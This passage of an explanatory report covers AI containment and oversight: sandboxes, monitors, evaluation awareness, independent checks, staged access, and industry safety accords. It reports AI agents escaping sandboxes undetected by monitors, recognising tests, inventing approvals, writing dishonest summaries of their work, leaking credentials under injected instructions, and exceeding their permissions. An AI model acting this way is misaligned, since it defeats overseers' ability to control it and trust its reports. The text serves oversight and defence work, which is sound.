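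Software that watches an agent's actions is becoming less reliable too. In one of the UK institute's experiments, models tried to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out undetected 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a weaker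 basis for oversight, and in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects this to continue as models become more capable.

### Making tests more realistic

If models recognise tests, testers can try to build tests that look like real work. Li and colleagues discuss a method in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. They found that different models write in recognisably different styles, and that the original model's style still affected whether a conversation looked real after testers had regenerated its last nine messages. They suggest using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

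The company could do something similar with its past billing faults by giving the agent the program as it was on the day each fault appeared. The test would be most convincing with real customer records, but using them would expose the data that containment is supposed to protect. Invented records are safer, but the agent could more easily recognise them as fake. The agent also can't send real charges to a bank during a test, and a capable model might notice that its actions have no effect outside the test.

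Studying real use avoids the problem of realism. Zhang's sessions were not tests, so the agents had nothing to recognise. But this method finds harm only after it has happened, and only if somebody can spot it in the record. The 2% figures are therefore rates of misconduct that left visible evidence, and might not include competent deception.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, instead of testing a model shortly before release. They could then examine how developers trained the model and how it behaved in internal use, as well as how it performs in a test it may recognise. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the argument is sound, since the problems that led to the Hugging Face incident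 began long before any final test.

### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal calculations may show that it suspects it is being tested, even if it never says so. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's internal states for the two prompts to get a direction that represented "real" as opposed to "test". They then measured how far the model's internal states for other prompts pointed in that direction.

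At the best layer of each network, this measure separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. But it barely predicted what the models would write. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the correlation between the internal measure and the written signs stayed below 0.19. So counting how often a model mentions a test could badly understate how often it represents one internally. Part of the separation may come from style, since benchmark questions read differently from casual chat.

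Researchers can also change these internal states. Pushing the models towards "test" made three of them write more often about being tested. For safety, it is more useful to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and then repeat the safety test. If the model behaves worse, the original result overstated its safety. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which such changes shifted safety-related behaviour.

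Suppressing a model's internal signals that it is being tested is probably the most promising way to find out whether that awareness matters, but it is far from a guarantee. Other signals may carry the same information, and strong interventions can damage the model's answers so much that the test means little. Anthropic has access to its own models, yet its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't examine the model's internal states, so it has to rely on the developer.

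### Checking the output independently

If the company can check the repair, it doesn't have to work out what the agent was thinking. The check has to be independent of the agent, which means staff choose it, run it on a machine the agent can't alter, and get the result directly. Getting the result directly matters because some agents in Zhang's sessions invented approvals.

Reports from newer models seem more honest. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This improvement will save honest users a lot of trouble. But the figure has the same weakness as any other test result, and one dishonest summary in 22 would still be too many for a billing system.

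To test the billing repair, staff could run the new program on last month's orders and compare every charge with what the customer should have paid. If the repair leaves 20 of 100,000 customers unbilled, a random sample of 1,000 would have about an 18% chance of including any of them. Checking all 100,000 customers' charges would find all 20. The comparison needs a trustworthy list of the correct charges, which someone may have to compile by hand because the old program has been charging people twice.

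A flaw that first takes effect next month would pass this check. A machine-checked proof could rule it out, because the proof also covers future orders, but only if the specification defines which customers the program has to bill.

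## Combining methods, and what pushes developers towards weaker ones

Comparing the repaired program with last month's orders catches some faults, and a proof about future orders catches others, so a careful company would use both. Engineers call this defence in depth. Babcock and colleagues recommended it in 2017, after finding that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. A company therefore has to assume that any one of its barriers may already be broken. After GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that relying on one "won't work".

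### Independent layers and shared causes

Suppose the billing agent's sandbox and the company's network filter each fail to stop 1% of attempts to leak customer records. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of attempts. Now suppose that a single fault also defeats both layers in 0.5% of attempts. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51%, which is 51 times as high. With *n* layers that each fail independently with probability *p*, and a shared cause with probability *c*,

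*P*(every layer fails) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

A third layer with the same weakness lowers the total only from 0.51% to 0.50%, while halving the shared cause lowers it to 0.26%. So the company gains more by finding out what its layers have in common than by adding another.

Combined methods can fail together if they share a dependency, such as a kernel. A container and the process restrictions inside it both rely on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. Babcock and colleagues advise combining techniques of different kinds, such as a virtual machine and a restricted programming language.

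Another is a single administrator who controls the sandbox, the filter and the logs, and could disable all three by mistake. Software can have the same problem. Pirch and colleagues found that many agents run their model, tools, memory and file access with the same level of trust. An attacker who takes over one part may control the rest.

A mistaken assumption can be just as damaging. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the machines were wrongly assumed to be offline, so the network was left open and Claude had less reason to hold back. Monitoring didn't make up for this. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, notes that even the organisations Claude attacked hadn't noticed.

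Multiplying the layers' failure rates also assumes that an attacker has to beat every layer in a single attempt. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, an attacker that keeps its progress needs about 100 attempts at each, while one that has to start over after every failure needs about 10,000 attempts at the first layer. Babcock and colleagues therefore want alarms alongside the layers, so that developers can shut an AI down before it builds on a partial success.

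Agents can keep their gains in surprising places, as OpenAI's test agents did through their message board. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what agents read carries over from one session to the next, such as saved notes. Hidden instructions that get into those notes load again every time the agent starts.

An alarm also needs somebody to act on it. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing.

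### What good training leaves over

A model's trained behaviour is a useful layer of defence, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the rise. A network filter that independently stopped 99% of the resulting leaks would reduce a 5.5% rate to about 0.06%.

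The exercise in which Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs had a far worse result because the malicious instructions came from the user. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and these didn't. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such tricks. But it does show that defences that very rarely fail against one kind of attack can fail almost every time against another.

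Adding a second model to check the first would probably not have helped much, since its input would also have looked like a user asking for ordinary work. A filter that blocks uploads to unknown addresses does so regardless of who wanted the upload.

Trained caution also varies between models and versions. CoSAI points out that anyone who can retrain a model can remove that caution entirely, which matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters are public. If the company switched its billing agent to a cheaper model, it might lose this layer even if it changed nothing else.

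Barriers have gaps of their own, and training may help to fill them. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that, while booking a gym class, cancelled a stranger's reservation using access it legitimately had, which no sandbox would have prevented. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) makes a similar point about the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which agents could do more than their operators meant to authorise and went beyond their permission in 10 of 122 runs without escaping.

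Tighter permissions would fix part of this. The gym's system could have let each agent cancel only its own user's bookings, and the billing company could cap refunds and allow them only for named customers. But the model's training may be the only protection when nobody has thought of the necessary rule.

### Isolation against visibility

A tight boundary lets a company supervise less. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, which avoids much of the approval fatigue that constant requests for permission cause.

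The same boundary can make supervision harder. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, hides the agent from the security software that companies use to watch for suspicious behaviour. Security teams deciding whether to use the product asked Anthropic about this, because some have to show that they can monitor their computers.

A monitor inside the virtual machine would record every command, but an agent that gained full control of the machine could tamper with it. A monitor at the boundary is harder to tamper with, but it records only what goes in and out. It would catch the billing agent trying to send out customer records but miss it writing a backdoor. Using both is better, especially if the inner monitor immediately sends its records to a log that the agent can't edit. A compromised agent could then stop new records but not erase old ones, and the gap in the log would be suspicious.

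CoSAI also wants blocked actions to raise an alarm, because "a boundary that blocks silently tells you nothing". If the sandbox blocks the billing agent from opening the payroll, no harm has occurred, but the company should know about the attempt. The agent may have misunderstood its job, or somebody may have taken it over.

Some methods make an AI almost impossible to monitor. An AI running under homomorphic encryption can't leak anything readable through its computer's behaviour, but nobody can watch it work either. Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities. Stronger isolation could widen that gap unless developers build monitoring into it from the start.

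### Widening access in stages

A company can change its level of containment over time. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It has been more cautious about public releases. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release. It expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards mature. It gives no numerical threshold for either condition, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a later release is justified.

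Governments can also get access to models before the public does. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an American arrangement under which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

For an agent, the easiest place to begin is with access that changes nothing. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can write to a live system. The billing company could proceed like this:

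| What the agent may do | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Read the code and invented customer records, and suggest a repair | A check that the sandbox has no open connection |
| Edit and test the code in the sandbox | Skilled attackers have tried to get out and failed, and their attempts set off alarms |
| Submit repairs for a person to publish | The agent has repaired past faults, and staff have checked the results independently |
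| Publish repairs to 1% of customers without approval | 300 submitted repairs in a row without a serious fault, and a tested way to cancel wrong bills |
| Publish repairs to everyone without approval | A proof that the program charges correctly, or far more experience than the company is likely to get |

The last step is demanding because the possible harm grows faster than the evidence. A bad repair released to 1% of the company's 100,000 customers can produce 1,000 wrong bills. If 1% of repairs are bad, that is an average of 10 wrong bills per repair. To keep that average when releasing to everyone, the company would need a failure rate of 0.01%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 repairs without a failure, or 58 years at ten repairs a week. The company would do better to keep the 1% limit for the first day of every release.

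A record of good behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a deceptive agent could behave well until it has more access. Testing the sandbox by having people and other models attack it gives developers a better basis for widening access.

Evidence goes out of date too. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep it at the same version, but a tool on someone else's server can change at any time after approval. If the company replaces its model or a remote tool changes, the agent should go back a stage until someone has repeated the relevant checks.

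### A model of the race

All this takes time, and a developer may worry that its competitors will skip it. Babcock and colleagues expected heavy containment to make any team that used it fall behind. They also worried that when a containment system became too hard to use, a frustrated researcher would disable an essential part of it to get the work done.

Their competitive scenario comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

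A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. However, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Neither raising nor lowering safety helps when the gain equals the cost, which gives

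*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
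| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know least about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, build trust or agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone.

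These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Real companies sell many products over many years instead of running one race with a single winner, and a careless company can be sued or lose customers. The model also assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by only a tenth of a unit, the same reasoning would give *s* = 10μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster would be zero in all four rows of the column where no team knows any capability. Containment that slowed developers less could therefore relieve some of the pressure to use weaker methods, even without an agreement between companies.

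### Pressure in practice

It is hard to prove that competition weakened a particular barrier. Competition could explain why OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of its package server, but so could ordinary impatience.

The popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with very wide-ranging functions, is more suggestive. Pirch and colleagues report that within five months it had become the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. By then it had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, 46 of them of high or critical severity. Security-focused alternatives usually offer fewer features. This suggests that weak protection hasn't deterred many people, though it doesn't prove that they prefer it, since a star is only a bookmark.

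Even developers that take containment seriously have not fully implemented it. CoSAI notes that Anthropic's July 2026 safety roadmap still included the goals of allowlisting outgoing internet traffic and preventing accidental internet exposure. Some of these controls may already have been partly in place.

Anthropic gives a commercial reason for accepting some risk. It divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while the possible damage keeps growing with the agent's abilities and access. But once an agent can do the work of a person or a whole team, not using it becomes expensive too. Anthropic concludes that this strongly favours adoption, as long as developers can make the products safe.

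Using a more capable agent can make sense for one company even if the total harm increases. Suppose a better agent fails on 0.1% of jobs instead of 1%, but a failure can now cost $1 million instead of $10,000. The average loss rises from $100 to $1,000 per job. But if the value of a job rises from $200 to $5,000, the better agent is still more profitable. Some of the loss may fall on outsiders who get none of the benefit, as it did on Hugging Face. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too little containment.

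### Containment as a way to deploy more

Anthropic's answer is to limit the damage. If a barrier in the last example capped the cost of any failure at $10,000, the average loss would fall to $10 per job, and a cautious company could accept an agent it would otherwise refuse. In practice, a container makes Claude Code more useful by letting it run unattended. Some customers also demand good containment, as the security teams' questions about Claude Cowork show.

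This argument is convincing for light containment and some medium containment, since a sandbox reduces capability little and saves people's time. It doesn't work for the heaviest methods, because limiting an agent to ten yes-or-no answers won't lead anyone to use it more widely.

Developers may also respond to the extra safety by giving the agent more access. After a sandbox has worked well for a few months, they may be tempted to let the agent publish its own repairs or to connect it to another database. The chance of a failure may be no higher than before, but the worst possible failure is more damaging. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence each increase in access requires.

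### What American companies have promised

An agreement could help with the part of the problem that cheaper barriers don't solve. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for four layers of oversight:

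1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

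The sentence about hacking is the closest the accord comes to a rule on containment. It specifies a result and lets each company choose its own sandboxes, filters and approvals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

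The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from 4 December. By then, they are also due to announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same date.

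Unlike the government's 30-day testing arrangement, the accord applies controls during training, when the trouble that led to the Hugging Face incident began.

The accord's four layers could still fail for the same reason. If the auditor and the board see only the records that the company's own controls produce, no layer will catch an incident missing from those records. An auditor who can run separate tests and read the original logs would be a much more independent layer. A company that sets itself a weak standard can also keep its promise while spending less time on containment.
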